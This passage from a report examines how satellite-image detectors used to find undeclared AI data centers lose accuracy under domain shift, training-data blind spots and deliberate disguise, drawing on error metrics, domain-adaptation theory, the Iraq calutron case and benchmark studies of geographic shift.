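# Domain shift and training-data blind spots in models that detect AI data centers

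## How detection models are used and scored in compliance monitoring

A detector is a trained model that marks whether or where a particular kind of object appears in an image or other sensor data. Researchers have built detectors for missile sites, coal plants, brick kilns and solar farms, and some people who study international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would like to use detectors to find undeclared data centers. Detectors learn from examples and often fail on sites unlike those examples, a problem called domain shift. How much this matters for an agreement on AI depends on how a monitor would use a detector and on what the published accuracy figures measure.

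### What the monitor is looking for

Suppose a country has signed such an agreement and handed over a list of its AI data centers. A monitor, perhaps an international agency or another signatory's intelligence service, has to check whether the list is complete. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists two violations that verification would have to catch: unauthorised training runs, and data centers that break agreed limits on, for example, their size, number or location.

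The proposed limits vary widely. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. Four give figures, and they would ban training above thresholds between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps in a computation). The largest training runs of 2024 used about 10^25 FLOP. The strictest proposal would also monitor any cluster with at least the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (a common unit of AI computing), which is about two servers' worth.

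Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect unilateral methods such as satellite imagery to show the broad shape of another state's activity, such as its investment in power supply, but to be of limited use for checking what its computers compute. Buildings are easier to detect, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that catalogues the largest AI data centers, defines them by their specialised chips, which are hidden under a roof. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accordingly rates satellite images as unlikely to separate AI data centers from other data centers. The realistic target for an image detector is therefore data centers in general. To find undeclared AI data centers among them, the monitor rules out the declared sites and investigates the rest by other means, such as inspections.

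### From labelled examples to a list of candidates

A trained person can often recognise a large data center from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish one from a warehouse or factory: cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. A building of similar size surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

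Monitors have difficulty knowing where to look. Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports and existing databases before it examines imagery. It estimates that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. A government that wants to hide a site will not announce it, so the monitor has to search whole regions, and there are more images than the available analysts can review. The same problem prompted Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known effort in this field. According to *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, Maven began in 2017 because drones were producing video faster than analysts could process it, and its core function was object detection.

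Building a detector starts with labelled examples of places with and without the object. In *Pollution tracker*, Manshausen, Watson-Parris and colleagues (2023) wanted to find industrial plants missing from public databases. They took over 4,000 coal and steel plants from those databases, downloaded a satellite image of each, and added an equal number of images centred a tenth of a degree of longitude to the east, where there was usually no plant. In *Detecting Brick Kiln Infrastructure at Scale*, Nazir, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled a far larger data set of more than 1.3 million image tiles from five regions of South and Central Asia.

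Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, over many passes through the examples, until images of the object receive high scores and the other images low ones. The model learns whatever visible patterns separate the two sets of images, without anyone writing a rule such as "look for fans on the roof", so the choice of negative examples matters a good deal. Telling a coal plant from a random patch of land some ten kilometres away is easier than telling a data center from a refrigerated warehouse.

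To search a region, the operator cuts the imagery into tiles and runs the model on each. The model returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the operator sets a threshold above which a tile counts as a detection. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) searched about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China this way. They trained on 101 missile sites elsewhere in the country, scored about 19.7 million overlapping image chips and kept those above 0.9. They then merged nearby detections and ranked the clusters by total score. This left 354 candidate locations, including all 16 missile sites known to be in the area.

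Analysts review the candidates at the end. In an earlier study of the same area, reviewers took about 42 minutes on average to review roughly 2,100 candidates, or little more than a second each. Data centers would probably take longer, because the reviewer has to look for cooling units and generators and may need a permit or a second image to decide.

### Testing on held-out data

Developers normally measure a detector's accuracy on held-out data, which are labelled examples set aside before training. Manshausen and colleagues used 80% of their images for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. Developers use held-out data because the labels already exist and because a model that had merely memorised its training images would do badly on new ones.

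It also rests on the assumption that images met in use come from the same distribution as those in the dataset. A random split puts the same countries, satellite and season in both the training and test sets. Both sets also share any choices by the developers that made the task easier. In the coal-plant data, every plant sat at or near the middle of its tile, the team had picked the least cloudy image available, and half of all the images showed industry.

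The model found 95% of coal plants in held-out data, but only 24 of the 51 known plants (47%) when Manshausen and colleagues ran it over an area of north-eastern India four degrees on a side. Those 51 plants were in the team's own data set, so unfamiliar plant designs are very unlikely to explain the drop. The team suspects that poorer images caused it, since tile edges cut some plants in half or left them off-centre, and clouds covered others. If so, the placement of tile boundaries could account for much of the drop.

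Cannaday and colleagues made their test harder by keeping every training site outside the search area, though both were in China.

### The measures of error

A false negative is a real site that the model fails to report, and a false positive is a report with no real site behind it. The standard measures combine these counts:

- Recall is the share of real sites that the model reports. One minus recall is the miss rate.
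- Precision is the share of reported sites that are real.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless places that the model wrongly reports.

When the object is rare, a detector can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision. Suppose a monitor has excluded all declared sites and 100,000 large buildings remain, of which 20 are data centers. A detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% finds 18 of the 20. It also flags 1% of the other 99,980 buildings, which adds about 1,000 false alarms. Only 18 of the roughly 1,018 flagged buildings are data centers, a precision of 1.8%. Overall accuracy, the share of all buildings classified correctly, is misleading here because this detector scores 99%, while a model that never flagged anything would score 99.98%.

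These proportions are realistic. In the Indian trial, the coal-plant model raised 890 flags with a precision of 3%. If the tiles did not overlap, the area held roughly 128,000 of them, so the false-positive rate was probably below 1%. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a detector with 99% accuracy would make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres of half-metre imagery if it scanned in overlapping squares 64 metres across, because it can make an error on every square. They warn of "error fatigue" among the analysts who review the results.

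The obvious relief is a higher threshold. It can only remove flags, never add them, and any data center whose score lies between the old threshold and the new one drops out along with the warehouses. Suppose that in the example the stricter setting cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1% and recall to 70%:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers found | 18 | 14 |
| Data centers missed | 2 | 6 |
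| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 12% |
| Review time at ten minutes per building | 170 hours | 19 hours |

The analysts save about 150 hours, but the number of missed data centers triples. Whether that is acceptable depends on what one missed site could do, which is a question about the agreement rather than the software. A monitoring plan can take this into account by setting acceptable error rates first and then working out the resources needed to meet them. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) takes this approach in its design for checking whether satellites carry nuclear warheads. It requires a 90% chance of detecting a single warhead in a whole constellation, accepts a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, and sends the resulting false alarms, perhaps ten or so, to a second, stricter inspection.

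Manshausen and colleagues also used two stages. They set a threshold of 50% for the first model, then fetched sharper images of the 890 flagged places and ran a second model with a threshold of 10%. That left 55 candidates, including 23 of the 24 known plants that the first model had flagged. This saved a lot of labour, but the second model was not run on the 27 known plants that the first had missed, and the system as a whole found 23 of 51.

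A better model can ease the trade-off between analysts' time and missed sites. When Cannaday and colleagues replaced an older network with a newer one, the number of candidates fell from about 2,100 to 354 without losing any known missile sites. For any one model, however, the threshold still sets the balance between the two.

Research papers often report a different figure, mean average precision (mAP), for detectors that draw a box around each object. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true outline is more than a set share, commonly half, of the total area the two cover. The evaluator gradually lowers the confidence threshold, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. This area is the average precision for one kind of object, and mAP is the mean over all the kinds in the test. mAP is useful for comparing models, but it does not measure how many data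 centers a detector misses. A detector that located every data center but drew every box far too large could score zero. mAP also does not give recall at the threshold the monitor has chosen.

Recall is an average over the sites in a test, so it can hide poor performance on one kind of site. Joshua Clymer's 2025 classifier is one of the few detectors built for data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every facility in the sample above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four of the smaller ones. Adding more large sites to the test would raise recall without any change in the model.

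### Why misses are harder to notice than false alarms

Analysts review a model's false alarms, reject them, see what they have in common, and can add them to the training data. A team that built a brick-kiln detector for India noticed that it sometimes reported power plants, which also have chimneys. *Scalable Methods for Brick Kiln Detection and Compliance Monitoring from Satellite Imagery* (2024) reports that the model mistook 33 of 4,738 power-plant images for kilns. After further training on other power plants, labelled as non-kilns, it mistook one.

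Misses get no comparable review, because analysts seldom look at buildings the model did not flag. Random spot checks help little. In the example above, 2 missed data centers are among nearly 99,000 unflagged buildings. An analyst who examined 1,000 of those buildings at random, which is as much work as reviewing all the flags, would have about a 2% chance of finding at least one of the two.

Missed sites tend to be discovered only when someone compares the results with an independent count, and even then the comparison can be hard to interpret. *Space to Policy* (2024) counted fewer brick kilns in the Indian state of Bihar than a field survey had. The detector may have missed some kilns, or some may have closed permanently and left no visible trace between the survey in 2022 and the satellite search in early 2024. A monitor looking for secret data centers would have no field survey to compare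 with.

The same gap affects published recall figures, which count only known sites. The missile-site search's perfect recall was measured on 16 known sites, 2 of which were listed only after an earlier machine-assisted search found them. Manshausen and colleagues found five coal plants that were missing from their databases, and describe their precision and recall as conservative for that reason. This is true of precision, but recall could also be lower than reported, because it leaves out any plant that both the databases and the model missed. The known data centers are mostly those that companies announced or journalists noticed, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its catalogue misses obscure sites, particularly those below 100 megawatts. Recall measured on such a catalogue describes performance on conspicuous sites, which are unlikely to include undeclared ones.

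## Domain shift, training-data blind spots and deliberate disguise told apart

An undeclared data center may look different from the catalogued ones because of the weather, local building habits or its owner's attempts to hide it. Any of these can lead a model to give a real site a low score, but the remedies differ. Training on winter images helps a model recognize data centers in snow, but it does little if the owner has removed the features the model relies on.

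Let x be an image of a large building and y its correct label, 1 for a data center and 0 for anything else. Images and labels have a joint distribution p(x, y) in the training domain (the places, seasons, sensors and designs from which the model learned) and q(x, y) in the deployment domain, where the monitor uses the model. Domain shift is any difference between these two distributions, and statisticians classify it by which part of the distribution changes. The marginal probability p(x) describes how common each kind of image is, and p(y) how common data centers are. The conditional probability p(y | x) is the chance that a building with a given appearance is a data center, while p(x | y) describes how data centers, or other buildings, tend to look.

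A hypothetical 40-megawatt data center can be used to test the definitions. It has chillers on its roof, a row of backup generators along one wall and a substation next door. A detector trained on images from another country scores it well above the threshold in a clear summer image.

### Four kinds of shift

Snow on the roof is a covariate shift. The distribution of images changes, so p(x) ≠ q(x), but any given image would still have the same correct label, so p(y | x) = q(y | x). An analyst would still recognise the hall from its generators and substation, and so would a perfect model. *Shift Happens* (2021) points out that covariate shift can make imperfect models perform worse. If the detector relies on the dark circles of rooftop fans, a white roof lowers its score even though the correct label hasn't changed.

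If the hall is in a country where a smaller share of large buildings are data centers, the problem is label shift. The class proportions change, so p(y) ≠ q(y), but data centers and warehouses look the same as before. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) writes this second condition as p(x | y) = q(x | y). Most detectors are subject to label shift as soon as they go into use, because developers choose the proportions in their training data. For example, industry appeared in a far larger share of the training images for Manshausen and colleagues' coal-plant detector than of the images of the Indian area it searched.

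A detector may be trained where perhaps 80 of every 100 large buildings with rooftop chillers are data centers, then used in a country where only 5 are, because most are cold storage. The probability of a label given the same visible features has changed, so p(y | x) ≠ q(y | x), which is concept shift. *Shift Happens* describes concept shift as generally hard to adapt to, because the relationship between features and labels has changed in an unknown way.

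*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detectors used outside their training domain, adds contextual shift, which covers changes in scene layout, object size and density, occlusion and surroundings. If o is the building and c its surroundings, so that x = (o, c), this shift can be written as p(c | o, y) ≠ q(c | o, y), meaning that the same building tends to have different surroundings. For example, moving the substation indoors leaves the hall looking the same, but the substation is no longer visible beside it, and a model that used the substation as a clue will give the hall a lower score.

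### Why fewer data centers can lead to more misses

Recall at a fixed threshold t is the probability that a real data center scores at least t, or q(score(x) ≥ t | y = 1). It depends only on how data centers look in the deployment domain. Pure label shift leaves that unchanged, so recall stays where it was. Precision does not. If π is the share of large buildings that are data centers, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

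precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

The detector in the earlier example has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In a country where 2,000 of 100,000 large buildings are data centers, it finds 1,800 of them and raises 980 false alarms, a precision of 65%. If only 20 of the 100,000 are data centers, as in that example, precision falls to 1.8%. The detector still recognises data centers as well as before, but its operators must reject 98 of every 100 flags and will probably want to fix the detector.

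To restore a precision of 65% at the same recall, the operators would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.01%, a hundredth of its earlier value. Raising the threshold achieves part of that reduction, but it also makes the detector miss more data centers. In the earlier example, it lost 4 of the 18 that the detector had found.

Correcting the scores for label shift can do the same damage. The standard correction multiplies the odds behind each score by the ratio of the new odds that a building is a data center to the old odds. A building with a score of 0.9 in the first country has odds of 9 to 1, and after correction its score is about 0.08. If the original score was an accurate probability, so is the new one. But an operator who still reports only buildings above 0.5 will miss this one.

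Something similar happens in the country with many cold stores. Data centers there look the same as elsewhere, so recall at the old threshold does not change and only false alarms increase. If the monitor adds local cold stores to the training data as negative examples, the retrained model may give less weight to chillers and score the imagined data center lower.

Pure label shift is also an idealisation, since a country with few data centers may also have smaller ones. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this as sub-population shift. The training distribution is a mixture of groups, written Σ αᵢpᵢ(x, y), and in the deployment domain the weights αᵢ become βᵢ. If a model recognised every large site and no small ones, as Clymer's classifier did in its test, its recall would equal the share of large sites. If that share fell from 90% to 50%, recall would too,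 even if large and small sites each looked the same as before.

### Blind spots and disguise

A training-data blind spot is a kind of site or condition with few or no examples in the training data. Suppose the owner had built the hall to a design that nobody has ever photographed. For images of that design, p(x) = 0 while q(x) > 0, so p(y | x) is undefined and the training data cannot show whether the correct label has stayed the same. The model still returns a score, but it was never trained on the correct answer for such images. The score might be high if the new design shares features with familiar ones.

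Blind spots can exist without any domain shift. If a design accounts for 1% of all data centers, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. A model trained on such a sample may miss every site of that design, even though the training and deployment domains are identical.

In deliberate disguise, the owner has chosen a hall that resembles a warehouse. Snowfall doesn't depend on how well the detector handles snow, but an owner who wants to hide a site can look for the affordable design that gets the lowest score. The loss from disguise can therefore exceed the average loss measured across ordinary changes of place or season, because that average includes many conditions the owner would never pick.

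More training data may not help. If a finished data center looks exactly like a warehouse, the same image could show either one, and even the best possible model can only estimate how often buildings that look like this are data centers. The monitor would need another sensor or an inspection to tell them apart.

### Where the categories overlap

The indoor substation fits nearly all of these categories. It is a contextual shift because the surroundings have changed. If the chillers and generators still identify the hall, it is also a covariate shift, because the image is new but the correct label hasn't changed. If every hall with chillers and no visible substation in the training domain was a cold store, it is concept shift, because the same view now has a different correct label. If the training data included no data center with an indoor substation, the model has a blind spot. If the owner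 moved the substation indoors because analysts look for substations, it is disguise. The image is the same in every case, so an analyst cannot tell the categories apart without knowing the training data and the owner's motive.

Label shift and concept shift overlap because label shift normally changes p(y | x) too. By Bayes' rule, when data centers become rarer, any given chiller-topped building is less likely to be one. In the cold-storage country, by contrast, the harmless buildings look different, so p(x | y = 0) has changed. Definitions in the literature do not always settle such cases. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tabulates which distributions each type of shift changes and which it preserves, and finds that the literature often leaves the others unspecified.

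The type of shift can even depend on the sensor. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) examines whether covariate shift persists when the available features carry less information. It does not always persist. In a sharp image, the generators and substation may be enough to identify a data center, so the same image should get the same label in any country. In a blurred image that shows only a large roof with chillers, the best guess depends on how common cold stores are in that country, so the covariate shift has become a concept shift.

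### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a model trained in one domain can be expected to work in another. For models that give a yes-or-no answer, they proved that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here h is the trained model, S (for "source") is the training domain and T (for "target") is the deployment domain. The left side is the target error, the share of buildings in the deployment domain that the model mislabels. The source error ε_S(h) is the same share in the training domain, and developers estimate it with held-out data.

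The divergence d(S, T) measures the difference between the two domains by comparing how often models of the chosen type disagree in each. Any two such models have one rate of disagreement about buildings in S and another in T. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs of such models. Measuring it requires no labels, because whether two models disagree does not depend on which is right.

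The last term, λ, is the sum of the error rates in the two domains for h*, the single model that does best across both together. A large λ means that no single model of this type works well in both domains.

The proof starts from the fact that the trained model can be wrong about a building only if h* is wrong about it or the two models disagree. Their disagreement rate in the deployment domain is at most their rate in the training domain plus half the divergence. In the training domain, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and half the divergence gives the bound.

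A monitor can estimate the divergence by training a second model to tell unlabelled images of the two countries apart. If the second model does little better than chance, models of that type can barely distinguish the two sets of images. Ben-David and colleagues tried this on product reviews, with clothing as the target, and found that models made more errors when trained on sources further from the target by this measure.

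*OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026) tested a related distance on satellite images from 25 countries, labelled with 62 kinds of building and land use. It compared models trained in another country with models trained in the test country itself. The loss of accuracy tended to grow with the distance, with a rank correlation of about 0.65 in magnitude for the best version of the measure. The distance is therefore a useful warning that a model may do worse in a country, but it leaves much of the loss unexplained.

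Nobody can measure λ this way, because one of its two terms is an error rate in the deployment domain, and counting errors there requires correct labels. Ben-David and colleagues treated λ as negligible for product reviews, since reviewers praise books and kitchen equipment in much the same words. They also observed that anyone with enough labels from the deployment domain to estimate λ accurately would have no need to adapt a model from elsewhere. A monitor lacks those labels. It may know the declared data centers in a country, but without a sample of undeclared ones it cannot show that one model recognises both.

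It is risky to assume that λ is small because two countries look alike. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives a counterexample. Source and target points alternate at tiny intervals along a line, so the domains are almost indistinguishable, yet every source point is labelled 0 and every target point is labelled 1. No point has two labels, so the covariate-shift assumption holds. A model that splits the line at some value can be perfect on the source and wrong about the whole target. The paper also proves that, without labelled examples from the target, no learning method can guarantee success from covariate shift and a small divergence.

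The example is artificial, but its point about covariate shift also applies to imagery. Two satellite images almost never match exactly, so identical images with different labels rarely turn up to contradict the assumption. A monitor therefore learns very little about an unfamiliar country by assuming covariate shift.

Even if the whole bound were small, a detector could still miss many data centers. The bound limits the average error over all buildings, and when data centers are rare, misses barely change that average, just as they barely change overall accuracy. A monitor could apply the bound to data centers alone, so that it limited the miss rate, but would then need images of the target country's data centers, including the undeclared ones, to estimate the divergence.

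The upper limits on error are also loose in practice. In the product-review experiments, the estimated distance alone was well above one half for two of the source categories, and an upper limit of 50% on the error guarantees nothing better than a coin toss.

Deshmukh and colleagues argue that the bound does not apply directly to detectors that draw boxes. Many such detectors first propose candidate boxes and then classify them, so the classifier's input depends on the model itself as well as on the country. If the first stage never proposes a box around a data center, no improvement to the classifier can recover it. The bound fits the tile-by-tile searches described earlier more closely, but even there it mainly helps separate what a monitor can measure from what it has to assume.

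### Iraq's calutrons

Human analysts can have blind spots too. Before 1991, Western intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was trying to enrich uranium but largely missed its most advanced effort, an electromagnetic isotope separation programme. This method uses machines called calutrons, which bend a beam of uranium ions with a magnetic field. The lighter ions, which are needed for a bomb, follow a tighter curve and land in a separate collector.

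The United States used calutrons in the 1940s. American analysts discounted the possibility that Iraq was using them because they had proved slow and inefficient, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991), and most experts expected centrifuges instead. That expectation was reasonable because calutrons of the wartime type use at least a hundred times as much electricity as centrifuges for the same amount of enrichment, according to OTA's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), written for the US Congress.

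Iraq, however, had cheap electricity to spare and did not build copies of the wartime machines. Davis and Kay, who both inspected Iraqi sites after the Gulf War, call overlooking the method "a major prewar intelligence error" in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), and they also blame international inspectors and independent experts. They say that Iraqi engineers added microprocessors, fibre optics and computer-assisted controls, and that an important reason for the misjudgement was that outsiders did not allow for such improvements.

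Analysts also had assumptions about what a secret nuclear site would look like. Iraq's main calutron plant was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and low-grade reports from human sources said it might be nuclear. Kay (1993) recalled in a talk that photo interpreters doubted it was a major site because they saw no security fence, anti-aircraft guns or power lines. But a military exclusion zone surrounded the whole area, and the electricity arrived underground. By Kay's account, the Iraqis had buried the line because someone had told them that interpreters look for power. If so, Tarmiya was a case of disguise as well as a blind spot.

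Coalition planners put Tarmiya on a secondary list of targets. A pilot with leftover weapons hit it, and reconnaissance photographs then showed cranes pulling objects like "giant frisbees" from the damage. An engineer who defected after the war revealed the calutron programme, and inspectors worked out the purpose of the main building partly from its enormous power supply. Eight of the planned 70 separators were running there. Davis and Kay estimate that the plant could have made enough uranium for one or two bombs a year at full capacity.

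Gsponer and Hurni (1995), in *Iraq's calutrons*, doubt that the agencies were so ignorant. They report that Gsponer learned of Iraq's interest in the method in 1979, while working in high-energy physics. They find it hard to believe that a programme with some 10,000 staff stayed hidden, and suggest that Western governments concealed how much they knew. Gsponer's experience is good evidence that clues existed. Their suggestion of a cover-up is largely inference, and it is hard to reconcile with Tarmiya's place on a secondary target list.

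Unlike a model with a blind spot in its training data, the analysts had examples. The United States had built calutrons and published much of the design data, which Iraq used. The analysts knew the method but judged it too unlikely, an error more like a badly chosen value of p(y) than an absence of training images. The rules about fences and power lines are closer to a model's blind spot, because they came from familiar sites and failed on an unfamiliar one. The inspectors could infer a building's purpose from its power supply without having seen a similar plant, which an image detector trained only to recognise examples cannot do.

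People and models also react differently to a discovered miss. Adding images of Tarmiya to a training set would mainly change a model's scores for similar-looking places. The analysts drew a much broader lesson. According to the *Case Study* of Iraq by a US commission on intelligence failures (2005), they became so wary of Iraqi deception that they treated evidence against a weapons programme as a sign of concealment. By 2002 most agencies had wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

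## What happens to accuracy when the place, season or sensor changes

The simplest way to measure how much accuracy a detector loses in a new country is to test it on held-out images from the country it was trained on, then on images from the new one. A lower score in the new country may mean that the model performs poorly there, or that those images are harder for any model. A better method takes two models, one trained on images from the new country and one trained on images from elsewhere, and tests both on the same images from the new country. The difference between their scores shows how much accuracy is lost by training elsewhere.

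Researchers call the reference score the in-domain baseline, and a weak baseline makes a loss of accuracy look small. This matters in nearly all the experiments below, which deal with vehicles, buildings, land cover, water and clouds. None of them tested a data center detector.

### Three climate zones

*Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* (Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli, 2025) introduces a set of tests called RWDS. The main test uses xView, a public collection of satellite images from around the world with 60 kinds of labelled object and a resolution of 0.3 metres per pixel. The team sorted the images by location into tropical, dry and temperate zones, and kept the 16 kinds of object with at least 30 examples in every zone.

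They trained six detectors on each zone separately, which made 18 models, and tested every model on all three zones. The six included Faster R-CNN, an older standard design, and two newer ones, GLIP and Grounding DINO, that had already learned to connect pictures with text. For each test zone, the team compared the model trained there with the average of the two models trained elsewhere:

loss = 100 × (mAP at home − mAP from elsewhere) / mAP at home.

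The losses ranged from 36% to 49% in the tropical zone, from 41% to 56% in the temperate zone, and from 7% to 25% in the dry zone. GLIP and Grounding DINO lost the least in all three zones.

It would be easy to conclude that deserts are easy for foreign models. The supplement to *Benchmarking Object Detectors* points to another explanation. It gives these mAP scores, in percent, for Grounding DINO, the best detector overall:

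| Test zone | Trained on tropical | Trained on dry | Trained on temperate | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical | 12.9 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 13.5 |
| Dry | 8.6 | 10.8 | 11.4 | 13.8 |
| Temperate | 7.2 | 6.9 | 13.1 | 12.9 |

The model trained on dry-zone images performed poorly even on dry-zone images, and the temperate model did better on them. The dry zone had only about 43,000 labelled objects for training, against 117,000 in the tropical zone and 125,000 in the temperate zone. If the model trained on all three zones is used as the baseline instead, Grounding DINO's accuracy loss in the dry zone rises from 7% to about 28%, while its losses in the other two zones barely change, at about 45%. The loss is still smallest in the dry zone, but the gap is much narrower than in the published figures.

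A monitor could face the same situation in a country with few known data centers. A model trained on other countries might do nearly as well there as a local one, because there would be too few examples to train a good local model.

Al-Emadi and colleagues also trained each detector on two zones and tested it on the third, with losses ranging from 6% to 47%. Grounding DINO's loss fell from 46% to 29% in the temperate zone and from 42% to 33% in the tropical zone. In the dry zone, its score improved from 10.0 to 11.0, but its loss rose from 7% to 12% because the second training zone raised the home baseline even more. Two zones also supply more images than one, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of variety from that of quantity. Adding a zone didn't always help, since Grounding DINO scored slightly higher on dry images after training on temperate images alone (11.4) than on temperate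 and tropical images together (11.0).

### Why a loss of mAP is not a miss rate

Suppose two detectors each find all ten data centers in a test. The first scores every data center higher than any other building, so its average precision is 100%. The second ranks a new false alarm just ahead of each data center, so half of its reports are wrong at each data center it finds, and its average precision is 50%. By the formula above, the second has lost half its accuracy, even though it found every data center.

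A small drop in mAP can also hide a complete failure on one kind of object. The RWDS scores average over 16 kinds, so if a detector did equally well on all of them and then became unable to find one, its mAP would fall by only about 6%.

Some of the loss comes from badly drawn boxes. RWDS averages scores over ten overlap requirements, from 50% to 95%. Mask R-CNN, another of the six detectors, lost 49% in the temperate zone when a box needed an overlap of 50% to count, and 66% when it needed 75%. Someone who only needs to know which building to inspect could ignore most of that difference.

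Al-Emadi and colleagues also broke down the errors of models trained on tropical images and tested on dry ones. The largest source of error was misclassification, where the model found an object in the right place but assigned it to the wrong class. The second largest was false alarms on empty background for GLIP and Grounding DINO, and missed objects for Faster R-CNN. Misclassification matters in data center detection because an analyst never sees a data center that the model labels as a warehouse.

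Two further RWDS tests deal only with buildings, which are closer to data centers than vehicles are. The models had to draw a box around each building in a disaster area and label it damaged or undamaged. On images of American floods, models trained in India scored 61% to 93% lower than models trained in the United States. On Indian images, models trained in the United States scored 51% to 72% lower than models trained in India, but that baseline was already very low, at only 4 to 7.

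Losses ranged from 53% to 86% across four North American hurricanes, although these were much closer together than India and the United States are. Label shift may explain some of this, since damaged buildings made up 82% of the training examples for Hurricane Matthew but only 21% for Hurricane Florence. Much of the task is also judging damage, which a search for data centers doesn't require. These figures are good evidence that models trained on buildings can transfer badly, but they don't reliably indicate how badly a data center detector would transfer.

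### Countries and continents

A monitor could also look for new construction by comparing two images of the same place taken years apart. *FOTBCD* (Moubane, 2026) tested models on this task with about 28,000 pairs of aerial photographs from 28 French departments. The score, intersection over union (IoU), is the area that both the model and the correct map mark as changed, divided by the area that at least one of them marks.

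A model trained on 25 of the French departments scored 0.82 on the other three. A model trained on images of Texas scored 0.74 on test images from its own data set but only 0.30 in France, and one trained on images of Christchurch, New Zealand, scored 0.89 on its own test images but only 0.34 in France. The French model scored 0.70 in Christchurch and 0.30 in Texas. Its score in unfamiliar French departments was therefore a poor predictor of its scores abroad, and the same may be true when a developer reports a test on "unseen regions" of one country.

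Moubane argues that varied training data are the key to good transfer, and the French model's score in Christchurch supports this. But the French and Christchurch photographs both have a resolution of 0.2 metres, while the Texas images have a resolution of 0.5 metres, so resolution could explain much of the difference between the two results. The French data set is also much larger than the Texan one. Another result is hard to interpret because the paper's table shows almost no loss of accuracy for the Christchurch model in Texas, while its text describes a large one. All the models used a component pretrained on a large body of satellite imagery, but this evidently did not protect them from losing accuracy.

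Çağlar and Temizel (2026), in *BELDE*, came closer to changing only the place. They trained models to label each pixel as one of seven types of land cover, such as trees, crops or buildings. Their training set covers much of Europe with more than a million image tiles from Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission with a resolution of 10 metres. They then tested the models on South Korea and on California and Nevada. They kept the same satellite mission and source of labels, and each image combined a year of observations, which removed most clouds and seasonal differences.

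All 17 models did worse abroad. How much worse, and where, depends on the measure. One of the best, MaxViT, had these scores:

| Measure | Europe | California and Nevada | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 82.9% | 66.4% | 58.2% |
| Pixels classified correctly | 88.4% | 65.7% | 82.5% |

The F1 score combines precision and recall for each of the seven land cover types and then averages the results, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. Korea is the harder place by this measure but much the easier one by the share of correct pixels. Trees cover 59% of the Korean images, and the models recognise trees well, so they can get most pixels right while failing on rarer types.

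The models probably did poorly in California and Nevada because of the land-cover types common there. Shrubs cover much of the Nevada desert but make up only 1% of the European training data, and the models identified them poorly even in Europe.

A data center detector, which also looks for something rare, would be in the Korean position.

In a similar but earlier comparison between continents, *Model Generalization in Deep Learning Applications for Land Cover Mapping*, Hu, Robinson and Dilkina (2021) trained one model on each of six continents and tested it on the others. Averaged over their table, the models classified 68% of pixels correctly on their own continent and 52% elsewhere. The accuracy of the model trained in Europe fell from 79% in Europe to 51% in Africa. The paper's text gives 71% and 42% for the same comparison, but the drop is about 28 percentage points either way.

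The labels came from a satellite product with a resolution of 500 metres and an accuracy of about 81%, so even a perfect model would have scored well below 100%. The North American model did better in Europe (67%) than in North America (53%). The North American test used only about 11 scenes, and accuracy varied greatly between scenes, so the 53% may be low by chance.

### Seasons

Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with seasons, training a model on scenes from one season and testing it on scenes from the others. On average, the models classified 54% of pixels correctly both in the season they were trained on and in the others. Only the summer model did best in its own season. The researchers nevertheless describe the effect of season as smaller than that of continent but not negligible.

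The season may still affect accuracy. Each scene in the data set shows one region in one season, so a model trained on winter scenes was tested on new places in both winter and summer. If the change of place caused most of the loss in accuracy, it would have lowered both scores and hidden the effect of the season. The tests within a season were also small, with roughly 9 to 17 scenes each. A better experiment would compare a model's scores on summer and winter images of each site.

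Seasonal averages can also hide a severe loss of accuracy in particular conditions. Most winter scenes have no snow, so a model could have a good winter average while failing on the few scenes with snow. Some of the most direct evidence on snow comes from the US military's experience with Project Maven, described below.

### A different satellite

Satellites differ in resolution, in the exact wavelengths they record and in how they convert light into numbers. In *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model*, Du, Del Prete and colleagues (2025) tested how a model performs when it moves from one satellite to another. They took a large general-purpose model trained on satellite images, compressed it to a sixteenth of its size, and trained it further to map clouds and floods in Sentinel-2 images. Then they ran it on images from Kanyini, a small Australian satellite launched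 in 2024.

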